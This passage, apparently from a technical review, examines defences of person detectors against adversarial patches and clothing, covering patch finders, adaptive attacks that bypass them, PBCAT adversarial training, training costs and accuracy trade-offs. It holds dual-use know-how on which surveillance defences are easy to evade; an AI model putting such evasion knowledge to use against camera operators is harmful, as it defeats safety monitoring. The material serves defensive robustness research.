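To test the defences physically, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 of their patches and took 540 frames with a phone, at distances of up to 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. Defences that had done well in digital tests generally did well here too. They performed worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where AP was 30 to 50 points lower than at other angles. PAD did worse than several other methods because it often mistook people for patches and blacked them out. Zheng and colleagues left patterns on clothes to future work, so this test didn't include creases or prints that wrap around the body.

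Zheng and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, which are computed with full knowledge of the defence. Many defences became much less effective, and SAC was easy to bypass. This conflicts with the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that SAC's AP was 45% under an ordinary attack and 44% under an adaptive one. Zheng and colleagues reused the attack from SAC's paper, but they put patches on people and used one patch for many photographs, whereas Liu and colleagues computed a separate patch for each image and placed it at random. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

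PAD held up best. Its outlining model makes it hard to compute how a change to the pattern would affect the defence, so Zheng and colleagues attacked it indirectly, by making the patch resemble its surroundings. PAD may be robust, or a better attack may be possible. Jedi also did relatively well, and its defence should be harder to get around, because making a pattern more predictable to avoid Jedi's entropy test also tends to make the pattern less effective against the person detector.

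### Is spotting a pattern easier than resisting it?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reviewed ten methods for detecting adversarial changes spread thinly over a whole image and concluded that the task was much harder than researchers had thought. They had assumed that detecting such changes would be easier than interpreting the image correctly in spite of them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, then proved that the two tasks are closely connected.

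Imagine a cautious classifier that may refuse to label an image. Suppose it is reliable for all changes up to some size ε. That is, it labels the original image correctly, and for any altered version within distance ε it either gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr shows how to turn it into a classifier that never has to refuse and is right for all changes up to half that size:

1. Run the cautious classifier on the altered image. If it gives a label, use that label.
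2. If it refuses, search all the images within ε/2 of the altered one until you find one that it accepts, and use the label it gives there.

The search must find an image that the cautious classifier accepts, because the classifier accepts the original image, which lies within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from the altered image, and so at most ε from the original. Within that distance of the original, every label the cautious classifier gives is correct.

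The search would take far too long to be practical. Tramèr uses the proof to check claims, because a claim to detect changes of size ε implies that a very slow classifier could resist changes of half that size. The claims for 12 of 14 published detection methods implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. One implied 75% accuracy where the best classifier managed 30%. The main reason was that most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks.

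The theorem doesn't cover adversarial clothing. The proof relies on adding distances, which doesn't work when a patch is measured in the usual way, by the size of the single area it covers. Suppose two copies of a photograph each have a patch of 100 pixels, one in the top left corner and the other in the bottom right. Each copy is only 100 pixels away from the original, but a single patch that turned one copy into the other would have to cover nearly the whole photograph. The theorem also concerns classifiers that give one label to an image, while a person detector has to find every person in it.

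Tramèr's criticism of the tests does apply to clothing. An operator who tests a retrained system only against the patterns on its list learns only how it handles those patterns. The results for SAC and Ad-YOLO show how differently a system can handle other patterns.

However, the operator may not need the software to detect the person behind the pattern. As Liu and colleagues note, a patch finder can also raise an alarm, and a guard can then look at the screen. To avoid setting off the alarm, the wearer needs a pattern that hides the body without looking like a known patch. False alarms could make the approach less useful, since shoppers also wear loud prints. The small losses on clean images don't show how often that would happen, because ordinary photographs probably contain few such clothes.

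## How adversarial training hardens a person detector

In adversarial training, a program keeps computing new patterns against the detector while it trains, so the training images always contain the patterns that currently fool it best. The operator doesn't have to collect patterns first, as they would when retraining the detector on known ones.

### Training against the worst case

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put the method into one formula:

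minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image and y for its correct labels. L is the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets further from the labels. δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of changes that the training allows for. E is the average over all training images. The inner part of the formula is a search for the most harmful change in S, which is much like designing a pattern. The outer part is a search for the weights that make this worst case as mild as possible.

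In one training step, the program takes a batch of images and adjusts the pixels a little at a time, as in the search for a pattern, to raise the loss while staying within S. If S allows a change of at most 4 levels out of 255, a pixel that starts at level 100 can move to 102 and then to 104, but the program cancels a third step to 106. The program then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. For the next batch, it repeats the search against the new weights.

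If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no change in S can fool the network on that image, including changes nobody has thought of yet. But this guarantee holds only if the program finds the worst case, and it can't try every change. To test the search, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, so if a much worse change exists, this kind of search is unlikely to find it. Their images were small and their changes were faint noise. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the trained networks classified 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of small colour photographs.

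Training on a fixed list follows the same formula, with S reduced to the patterns on the list. The weights can reach a low loss by fitting those few patterns, and may lose that fit when the list changes. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) observed this with YOLOv10 in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. Over five rounds, they computed patches against the current version and trained the next version on the finished patches. In one variant, each round used three new patches and dropped the old ones. Each new version did worse against the previous round's patches than the version it replaced. Keeping all the old patches on the list solved that problem, but the retrained versions still recovered only part of the AP they lost to newer patches.

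### What PBCAT does to a training image

For clothing, the hard part is choosing S. Earlier adversarial training of detectors relied on faint noise, a change of a few levels to every pixel, which clothing can't produce because it covers only part of the camera image. Some methods changed the loss function. Another, RobustDet, changed the network, adding a part that detects whether an image has been attacked and layers that switch weights accordingly. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), RobustDet was more accurate than two of the earlier methods on both clean and altered images.

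Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined this noise with patches. PBCAT stands for Patch-Based Composite Adversarial Training, and it alters each training image in four steps:

1. It gives every labelled object, whether a person or a bicycle, a 50% chance of a square patch. The side of the square is 28% of the diagonal of the object's box, and its position varies at random around the middle of the box.
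2. It divides the square into 64 small squares and measures how strongly the loss responds to the pixels in each one. This response is the gradient.
3. It keeps the 32 small squares with the largest average gradient and drops the other 32. In the ones it keeps, each pixel value can rise or fall by up to 64 levels.
4. It adds faint noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

In a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, the original square has sides of about 63 pixels and covers a fifth of the box. The remaining parts cover a tenth.

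The patch's position is random because, if it were always in the same place, the detector could learn to infer the edges of the box from the patch instead of from the person. The 50% chance is meant to keep the detector accurate on people who wear nothing unusual.

Searching thoroughly for the worst pattern takes many passes through the network before each change to the weights. PBCAT uses a shortcut called free adversarial training. The backward calculation that shows how to change the weights can also show how to change the pixels, so the program updates both at once. It uses each batch several times in a row (eight in the main experiments) and carries the pattern over instead of starting afresh. The pattern is always slightly out of date and probably falls short of the true worst case, but training takes little more computing time than ordinary training.

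PBCAT also has to start with a feature extractor from a network that has already gone through adversarial training on a large collection of photographs. Li and colleagues found no such network for the YOLO family, so they left YOLO out. This omission matters because designers computed many of the patterns described so far against YOLO detectors.

### How much it helps

Li and colleagues trained three detectors on COCO: Faster R-CNN, FCOS (which finds and classifies objects in a single stage) and DN-DETR (based on a transformer). They tested each with adaptive attacks, computing every pattern anew against the trained detector. They pasted the patch of Thys and colleagues onto pedestrian photographs and rendered the two clothing textures on a digital figure. In the table, "faint noise" refers to AdvOD, the best earlier adversarial training method in their comparison.

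| AP under adaptive attack | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ordinary training | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, faint noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, PBCAT | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
| FCOS, ordinary training | 53.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| FCOS, faint noise | 29.9% | 30.1% | 17.7% |
| FCOS, PBCAT | 58.0% | 55.1% | 26.0% |
| DN-DETR, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.8% |
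| DN-DETR, faint noise | 23.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DN-DETR, PBCAT | 56.3% | 16.8% | 56.8% |

The Faster R-CNN results are the strongest evidence so far that an operator can prepare for clothing in advance. PBCAT never trained on AdvTexture or AdvCaT, and the attacker had full access to the trained detector. In the same test, Li and colleagues tried ten defences that don't use adversarial training, including SAC, Jedi, NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. None of them had an AP above 6% against either clothing texture. Against the patch they did better. Jedi reached 64% and SAC 57%, both slightly ahead of faint-noise training. (The paper's text calls SAC the best of the ten, but its own results put Jedi first.)

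The gain against AdvTexture may be smaller than it looks. In these AP figures, a detection again counts as correct only if its box overlaps the person's true box by more than half, the rule that inflated AdvTexture's success in the tests by Hu, Chu and colleagues. Some of the rise from 0.2% to 60.2% could therefore come from better-fitting boxes around people the detector had already found. The AdvCaT figures should depend much less on that rule.

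Both textures also limit the designer to repeating a block or using camouflage. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* let every pixel on the garment vary freely and reduced the AP of a Faster R-CNN trained with faint noise to 6%.

Results for the other two detectors are uneven. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's AP against AdvTexture to only 16.8%, and FCOS's against AdvCaT to only 26%. Against the patch, FCOS gained just four points over ordinary training. Training with faint noise gave DN-DETR no protection against clothing and made FCOS much worse against the patch. For FCOS and DN-DETR, Li and colleagues used smaller training patches and halved the limit on how much each pixel could change, to 32 levels, so the low figures could reflect milder training as well as the design of the detector. Either way, an operator can't assume that a training recipe that worked for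 one detector will work for another.

In another test, the attack was a small square covering 1% to 5% of the person's box, which the program computed separately for every person in every photograph. With Faster R-CNN, AP for people was 17.5% after ordinary training, 30.1% after training with faint noise and 34.5% after PBCAT. No wearer could carry out this attack, because the print would have to change with each frame. Although the attack closely resembles the patches used in PBCAT's training, PBCAT's lead over training with faint noise was only about four points. Its lead was 17 to 30 points against clothing, which looks quite different from those patches.

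The evidence from real clothes is thin. Li and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN on four videos supplied by the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The ordinary version often missed the wearer, while the PBCAT version found the wearer in most frames, but Li and colleagues give no percentages. The clothes already existed and weren't designed to fool the PBCAT version, so this wasn't an adaptive attack. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are enough because printing and lighting usually weaken a pattern. That seems reasonable for a detector that does well digitally, but it doesn't replace counting the frames in which the detector finds a person wearing the real clothes.

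### What the training patches contribute

Li and colleagues trained further versions of Faster R-CNN with parts of PBCAT left out to find out which parts matter. The table also includes the detectors with ordinary and faint-noise training for comparison.

| Changes to the training images | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Whole square patches | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
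| Faint noise | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Whole square patches and faint noise | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| Random half of the small squares, and faint noise | 59.0% | 14.2% | 47.0% |
| Half with the largest gradients, and faint noise (PBCAT) | 77.6% | 60.2% or 63.3% | 56.4% |

Training on whole square patches gave no useful protection against clothing, and the AP against patches was even slightly lower than after ordinary training. This is odd, because Ji and colleagues improved a YOLOv2 detector by retraining it with a set of finished patches. The difference may be because their patches used the full range of colours, while PBCAT's training patches can shift each pixel by only a quarter of the range. The detectors and the rest of the training also differed, so this is a guess.

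Faint noise worked much better on its own, although it looks like neither a patch nor a garment. When Li and colleagues combined it with whole squares, AP rose by 17 points against the patch but fell by 6 points against AdvTexture and 20 against AdvCaT. The AdvOD detector comes from an earlier project, but PBCAT largely follows AdvOD's training recipe, so the comparison is fairly close. It suggests that making a detector more resistant to squares can make it less resistant to clothing.

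Breaking up the squares helped because the small squares that PBCAT keeps form a different ragged shape each time, so the detector can't simply adapt to a square outline. But the shape alone isn't enough. When the program chose the 32 small squares at random, AP against AdvCaT rose from 20% to 47%, while AP against the other two attacks fell. Only choosing them by gradient, which puts the changes where the detector is most vulnerable, worked well against all three.

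Li and colleagues report two figures for AdvTexture under apparently identical settings, 60.2% in the main comparison and 63.3% in two of the tests of individual parts. They don't explain the discrepancy, but a difference of three percentage points wouldn't change any of these conclusions.

### Why larger patches made things worse

If small patches don't prepare the detector for clothing, an obvious remedy is to train it on clothing-sized patches. Li and colleagues tried larger squares, each containing 16 small squares instead of 64. The second column gives their sizes for a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high.

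| Side of the square, as a share of the box's diagonal | Area of the square, as a share of the example box | AP, patch by Thys and colleagues | AP, AdvTexture | AP, AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 20% | 78.3% | 50.8% | 46.2% |
| 42% | 45% | 80.4% | 49.1% | 38.5% |
| 57% | 80% | 63.4% | 24.6% | 43.6% |

Doubling the side of the square halved the AP against AdvTexture, the kind of attack that larger patches should have helped the detector resist. Li and colleagues call this a collapse in training and offer two guesses about the cause. A large patch with few limits can wipe out most of what identifies the object, leaving the detector little to learn from. The network may also be too small to handle such strong changes. Mądry and colleagues similarly found that networks needed far more capacity to withstand attacks using faint noise than to classify ordinary images.

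The first guess fits where the patches are placed. A real outfit leaves the head, hands and body outline visible. A randomly placed square can cover the head and cut across the outline, so it may remove the clues a detector needs to find someone in adversarial clothing. Training on rendered clothes would avoid this, but PBCAT instead uses faint noise, which covers the whole person but is too weak to obscure the image.

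The results are also sensitive to the other settings. Keeping 70% of the small squares instead of half cut the AP against AdvTexture to 19%, and keeping 30% cut it to 44%. Choosing individual pixels instead of small squares gave the highest AP against AdvCaT, 59%, but only 20% against AdvTexture.

Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks used for their main results. The training images did not include the clothing patterns, but the patterns may still have influenced the choice of settings. If so, a truly new garment would probably do better against PBCAT than AdvTexture and AdvCaT did. Xiaolin Hu, one of the researchers, also worked on both textures, which makes a badly executed attack less likely, but a test by another group with a different garment would be stronger evidence.

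### Attacks outside the training

A general problem with adversarial training is that it may not carry over to unfamiliar attacks. *LipSSD* (2026) notes that for object detectors, the training usually depends on one attack goal, one limit on the size of the changes to the image and one loss function, any of which may restrict what the detector can resist later.

Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on two patches that had been computed against an ordinary Faster R-CNN, and it did well against both. Against T-SEA, which was designed to transfer between detectors, PBCAT raised the AP from 32% to 91%. Against a natural-looking patch, of the kind that patch finders tend to miss, it raised the AP from 54% to 86%. PBCAT doesn't have to recognise a patch as a patch, which may be why the natural look didn't help. However, these attacks were much easier to resist than the adaptive ones because they weren't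 computed against PBCAT.

How well adversarial training protects a detector can depend more on the object carrying the patch than on the patch's pattern. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLO detector against patches on stop signs only, then attacked it with patches on stop signs, people, cars and traffic lights. The training reduced the success rate of attacks on stop signs from 38–85% of images to 9–19%. Attacks on people succeeded in 68% of images with a rectangular patch, compared with 69% before training, and in 65% with a square patch, compared with 59% before. The detector gained some protection against patches on cars and traffic lights, but much less than for stop signs.

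The failure on people is more striking because these attacks were not adaptive. Wu, Guo and colleagues were promoting their own defence, which varies the detector's weights at random from frame to frame, so they had reason to show the limits of adversarial training. Still, their figures clearly show that hardening a detector for vehicles doesn't harden it for pedestrians. PBCAT avoids this gap because it puts patches on all 80 kinds of object in COCO, including people.

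Training may not always need to search for the worst case. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find cars from above. They put patches of random pixels on the cars and blacked out everything outside the cars' boxes, then later mixed the full images back in so that the detector wouldn't learn to treat anything not black as a car. Under attack, the detector's confidence was up to 0.32 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than with the best earlier defences, and tests with printed patches also showed a gain. They chose random patches because they had fewer than 1,000 labelled images and considered the usual worst-case training unstable with so little data. But a flat patch on a car roof looks much the same in every frame, unlike a shirt on someone walking, and the random row in the PBCAT experiments suggests that random patterns shouldn't be relied on for clothing.

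Combining adversarial training with a filter is another way to widen the protection. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) split each image into layers of detail, from fine speckle to broad blotches. In nearly all the layers, AdvTexture and the patch by Thys and colleagues had much stronger contrast than ordinary parts of a photograph. The filter blurs every area whose contrast exceeds a threshold in any layer, then passes the result to a detector trained with faint noise.

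Each part compensates for a weakness in the other. A bold pattern triggers the blurring, and if a designer lowers the contrast to stay under the threshold, the pattern becomes more like the faint changes the detector was trained on. Zhang and colleagues report that AP under adaptive attack was more than 21 points higher than with earlier defences. Several of them also worked on PBCAT, but here they used the older detector trained on faint noise. As with patch finders, ordinary shirts with loud prints could trigger the filter.

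## What adversarial training costs

Most of the computing in adversarial training goes into the attacks. In ordinary training, each update of the weights takes one pass through the network, in which the program runs a batch of images forwards and then works backwards to find how each weight affects the loss. Each step of an attack takes a similar pass to find how each pixel affects the loss. With K attack steps before each update, an update takes about K + 1 passes instead of one.

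*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports times that roughly fit this rule. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, took 780 minutes, and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418 minutes, about seven times as long. A program can skip some of the work in an attack step, because the step doesn't require calculating how the weights affect the loss. That may be why *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts an update with ten attack steps at nine times the computation of an ordinary update instead of eleven.

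### Free and fast training

PBCAT uses a shortcut called free adversarial training, which comes from Shafahi and colleagues. Each pass updates both the image's pixels and the model's weights, so repeating every batch m times gives the attack m steps. To keep the total number of passes the same, training goes through the dataset 1/m as many times. With m = 8, training took 785 minutes, and the classifier got 46.8% of attacked images right, compared with 45.8% after the seven-step training.

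Repeating batches can make the network forget other images, because it sees the same few again and again. As the number of repetitions, m, rose from 2 to 10, accuracy on clean images fell from 91% to 84%, and accuracy under attack stopped improving after m = 8. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), whose project produced the AdvOD detector, found a similar limit with Faster R-CNN in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. Going from four repetitions to six lowered AP under attack from 32% to 31% and AP on clean images from 70% to 65%. Training with a full ten-step attack took roughly ten times as long as training with four repetitions and gave almost the same result.

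In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to a single attack step, which researchers had dismissed as too weak, but first added random noise to the image, within the allowed limit. Each update takes two passes, one for the pixels and one for the weights. On the same graphics card, one run through CIFAR-10 took 13 seconds with free training, 25 with their method and 105 with a seven-step attack, close to the expected ratio of 1 to 2 to 8.

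Fast training still finished first, because it needed only 15 passes through the data to reach 45% accuracy under attack, while free training needed 80. Fast training took 6 minutes, and the other two methods took about 17 each. The original seven-step recipe would have taken 83 hours on the same card. Most of the saving from 83 hours therefore comes from general techniques for speeding up training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, and little of it has to do with the attack. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, fast training took 12 hours on four cards and free training took 52.

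Training against a single-step attack can leave a classifier with no resistance to stronger attacks, and a supplier who checked only accuracy on clean images would not notice. When Wong and colleagues started the single step from the unaltered image, the trained classifier got 85% of clean images right but none under a multi-step attack. Doubling the step size caused the same failure even with a random start. They call this catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns, often suddenly, to resist only the changes that the single step produces. Testing a small batch with a stronger attack during training reveals the failure. Stopping at that point preserved some of the robustness, and the classifier then got 39% of images right under attack, but only 71% of clean images.

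A random start doesn't remove the cause. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a random start fails when the allowed changes are larger. The paper attributes its benefit to a smaller average change. A single step approximates the loss as a straight line, which is nearly accurate for small changes. Patches that shift pixels by 64 levels make much larger changes, so an operator has reason to be wary of one-step training for them. The collapse is still a current problem, and *SORA* (2026) judges fast methods partly by whether they can overcome it.

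### Why patches on people cost more

The program has to calculate where to put a patch as well as how to change each pixel, while faint noise requires only the pixel changes. A photograph may also contain several people, each a possible place for a patch.

Three earlier projects dealt with patch position for classifiers, where an image usually contains one object. In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) try t positions at each of k attack steps. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) spend t steps finding a position and then k steps on the pattern. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) keep a stock of patches, try p of them on the image, and then improve the pattern in one more step.

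In PBCAT's appendix, Li and colleagues calculate how many passes each method would need for one update on an image with n objects. The last column gives the result for five people, ten attack steps, four positions and ten candidate patches.

| Method | Passes per update | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | n × k × (1 + t) | 5 × 10 × 5 = 250 |
| Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik | n × (t + k) | 5 × 14 = 70 |
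| Metzen and colleagues | n × (p + 1) | 5 × 11 = 55 |
| PBCAT | 1 | 1 |

PBCAT needs only one pass, however many people there are, because that pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the image.

The same fact suggests that the comparison overstates the computation the older methods need. Multiplying by n assumes that the program works on one person at a time. An adapted version could probably move and improve the patches on all five people together, which would reduce the totals in the example to 50, 14 and 11 passes. The patches might interfere with each other a little, but PBCAT allows this too. Even so, a factor of 11 would turn a two-day training run into a run of about three weeks.

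Li and colleagues also measured actual training times on eight RTX 3090 cards. The prices use the $1 per card-hour assumed earlier.

| Detector | Faint noise (AdvOD) | PBCAT | Price of PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 hours | 44 hours | $352 |
| FCOS | 26 hours | 38 hours | $304 |
| DN-DETR | 32 hours | 48 hours | $384 |

They call the increase in training time slight, although it is 50% for DN-DETR. They attribute most of it to choosing patch positions, which their program does on the CPU, and expect that moving this step to the GPUs would reduce it.

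PBCAT takes about as much compute per pass as ordinary training, but it trains for 48 passes through COCO, twice as many as Li, Chen and Hu used for most of their detectors. The total cost is still modest, about the same as Ji and colleagues needed to retrain YOLOv2 on a list of known patches, so an operator has little financial reason to prefer that method.

### A backbone that is already robust

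These times exclude training the backbone, the feature extractor that PBCAT takes from a network already adversarially trained on ImageNet. An ordinary backbone is trained on the same kind of image collection, but without attacks.

Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN on COCO with faint adversarial noise, once with an ordinary backbone and once with a robust one. The robust backbone raised the AP from 19% to 26% under attack and from 41% to 49% on clean images. In another experiment, they extended the adversarial training of a detector with an ordinary backbone tenfold, but its robustness levelled off well below what the robust backbone gave in a fraction of the time.

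Adversarial training of a backbone usually involves two or three attack steps, so it takes three or four times as long as ordinary training. For common designs such as ResNet-50, anyone can download an adversarially trained backbone for free. The exception in 2025 was the YOLO family, whose designers build their own backbones. A supplier may have trained a robust YOLO backbone privately since then. In 2026, Bayer and colleagues still judged adversarial training alone insufficient for YOLOv10, though the backbone may not be the reason.

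Money is probably not the reason YOLO lacks a robust backbone. Wong and colleagues trained a robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12 hours on four graphics cards, for about $50 at the assumed price. It classified 30% of images correctly under attack, while the ResNet-50 that Li, Chen and Hu downloaded classified 36% correctly under what was probably a stronger attack. A more robust backbone also makes the detector more robust. When Li, Chen and Hu switched Faster R-CNN to a newer backbone design with 49% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, the detector's AP under attack rose from 26% to 32%. A supplier would therefore want the slower, more thorough training, but for a network of this size it should still cost only hundreds of dollars.

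Training the rest of a small detector can take even less compute. Wu, Guo and colleagues trained a small YOLO with AdROD, their defence with randomly varying weights, in about ten hours on one GPU.

### More photographs

Robustness also takes more data than ordinary accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple model of images in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018).

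Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels and belongs to one of two classes. In the first class, each pixel averages either +1 or −1, in a fixed pattern. The second class has the same pattern with every sign reversed. Random noise about five times as large hides the pattern. A simple classifier uses one training image from the first class as its weights, multiplies each pixel of a new image by the corresponding weight, and adds the results. If the total is positive, it assigns the new image to the first class.

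Those weights are nearly all noise. But that noise is unrelated to the noise in the new image, so over 10,000 pixels the errors mostly cancel, and the classifier is almost always right. Suppose an attacker then shifts every pixel by 0.5 in the direction that lowers the total. Each shift opposes that pixel's weight, noise included, so the errors add up instead of cancelling, and the classifier is almost always wrong. If the classifier averages 16 training images instead of using one, the noise in its weights shrinks to a quarter, and it is almost always right even under attack.

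In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, one training image can be enough for ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of pixels. This holds for any learning algorithm. The proof covers faint changes to every pixel, so it can't be used to calculate how many photographs an operator needs to train a detector against adversarial clothing.

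Adversarial training can require enormous amounts of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained their most robust classifier on 500 million samples, most of them synthetic. Detectors have less training data available because someone has to draw a box around every object. COCO has about 118,000 training images. Li, Chen and Hu see this shortage as one reason a robust backbone helps so much, since the backbone has already learned from a larger collection of images that needs no boxes. PBCAT used only COCO and a public backbone, so an operator using it would not have to collect or label photographs.

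### What happens to people in ordinary clothes

A hardened detector may do worse on people who aren't trying to evade it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) constructed a case where this is unavoidable. Again with invented numbers, suppose a classifier must choose between two labels, +1 and −1. One strong clue has the right sign in 95% of cases. Another 100 weak clues each average 0.3 times the label, with random noise of about 1, so each alone is right only 62% of the time.

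The average of the weak clues is right in 99.9% of cases, so ordinary training will rely on them. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.6 moves each weak clue's average value from 0.3 to −0.3, and the classifier is then wrong in 99.9% of cases. The strong clue is too large for this shift to reverse, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, but its clean accuracy is about five points lower. Any classifier that is right in 99% of clean cases can be right in at most 19% under this attack.

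TRADES, a training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), lets the operator choose a balance. It minimises

L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. D measures the difference between the network's outputs on the altered and clean images, and β sets the weight of that difference. Setting β to zero gives ordinary training. A higher β makes the outputs more stable but usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

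For person detection, the loss can look negligible. The table gives the AP of Faster R-CNN on images without any attack.

| Clean images | Ordinary training | Faint noise (AdvOD) | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, pedestrians | 96.2% | 95.9% | 95.4% |
| Rendered figures | 86.4% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| COCO, 80 kinds of object | 62.2% | 49.3% | not stated |

PBCAT lost less than one point on INRIA and gained six on the rendered figures. But the same faint-noise training that lost 0.3 points on INRIA lost about 13 on COCO. INRIA is an easy test, since even the ordinary detector finds nearly everyone. In the terms of Tsipras and colleagues' example, a head, shoulders and legs may be strong enough clues for the detector to manage without the weak ones. That would explain the pattern, although nobody has tested it here. Li and colleagues leave open whether robustness against clothing has to reduce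 clean accuracy.

On COCO, under a stricter score that requires well-fitting boxes, faint-noise training lowered the AP for large objects from 53% to 41%, a fall of about a quarter, and for small objects from 24% to 15%, more than a third. These figures cover all 80 kinds of object. If they hold for people, an operator is likely to notice the loss most at the far end of a car park, where a wearer's pattern is too small to work well anyway.

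Even a small loss of accuracy on ordinary people can outweigh the gain when few people wear adversarial clothing. Suppose ten of a station's 100,000 daily visitors wear it. If hardening raises the share of ordinary visitors the detector misses from 2% to 3%, it misses about 1,000 more people a day in order to find at most ten. Hardening is then not worthwhile for counting passengers. For an alarm at a fence, whether it is worthwhile depends on how many intruders would think of wearing an adversarial pattern. An operator should therefore measure the loss on footage from its own cameras, because it can't be determined from INRIA or COCO.

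### Whether a larger budget would solve the problem

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far money alone could take adversarial training. They trained classifiers of many sizes on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel and fitted a formula to the results. With perfect synthetic images, it reads

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are estimated constants. The first two terms shrink as the operator spends more, though each further gain takes more spending than the last, and E stays the same regardless of spending.

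Their best classifier reached 73.7% accuracy under attack, three percentage points above the previous record, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts a ceiling near 90%. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many, which would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics cards.

People also misclassified many of the images that still fooled the classifier. The attack had sometimes changed an image of a horse so much that it no longer looked like a horse. Human accuracy over the whole test was about 90%, which matches the ceiling. Only three people took part, all members of the research team.

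This ceiling probably doesn't apply to clothing, because a guard can still see a person in a patterned sweater. Progress below the ceiling may well be slow for clothing too, though no one seems to have measured it for person detectors. The experiments also suggest that suppliers can spend their money better. A classifier with 79 million weights beat the earlier record-holder, which had 267 million, by training on more images with the same amount of compute.

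A newer result looks more favourable to large models, though it does not concern adversarial clothing. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a vision model's size. That average covers random noise, masks and corrupted images, which are much milder than a pattern computed to fool the model.

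*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing adversarial training needs to bring the attack success rate below 10% in language models that sort spam from ordinary messages. The computing needed grew with model size to the power of about 0.6, while the computing for the original training grew in direct proportion to size. A model ten times as large would therefore need about four times as much computing for its defence. But when the training used a weaker attack, models of every size missed the 10% target. If detectors behave similarly, hardening a larger network takes less computing relative to its original training, but the larger size can't make up for training against a weak attack.

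### Which bills come back

An operator hardening a detector for the first time pays for several things it can reuse in later rounds. It can reuse the robust backbone and the photographs until the supplier changes the network's design. Finding good settings is probably the largest of these costs. Li and colleagues describe ten versions of Faster R-CNN trained with different parts or settings of PBCAT. Training all ten, at 44 hours each, would cost about $3,500.

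Each later round needs new tests and a new training run, which costs roughly $300 to $400. The tests should include patterns computed against the new version of the detector, and these cost about as much as a wearer's own search. Someone also has to check the new version on clean footage. That may take more staff time than everything else together, but none of these projects reports staff costs.

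The supplier pays these costs once for all the cameras that use the same model. Spread over 10,000 cameras, a $352 training run costs less than four cents per camera, and monthly retraining would cost about 42 cents per camera a year. A small operator with 20 cameras and its own unusual detector would pay $17.60 per camera for each run.

Unlike training, running the detector takes computation for every frame on every camera. PBCAT doesn't increase this computation, because it changes only the detector's weights. A larger and more robust network would increase it, but the supplier can often use a smaller network and train it more. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a classifier half the ideal size can be just as robust with about 10% more training. Li, Chen and Hu gave their detectors deeper backbones and slimmer parts for drawing boxes. AP under attack rose by about one or two points,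 and the detectors ran at least as fast as before.

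## Recomputing the pattern against the retrained detector

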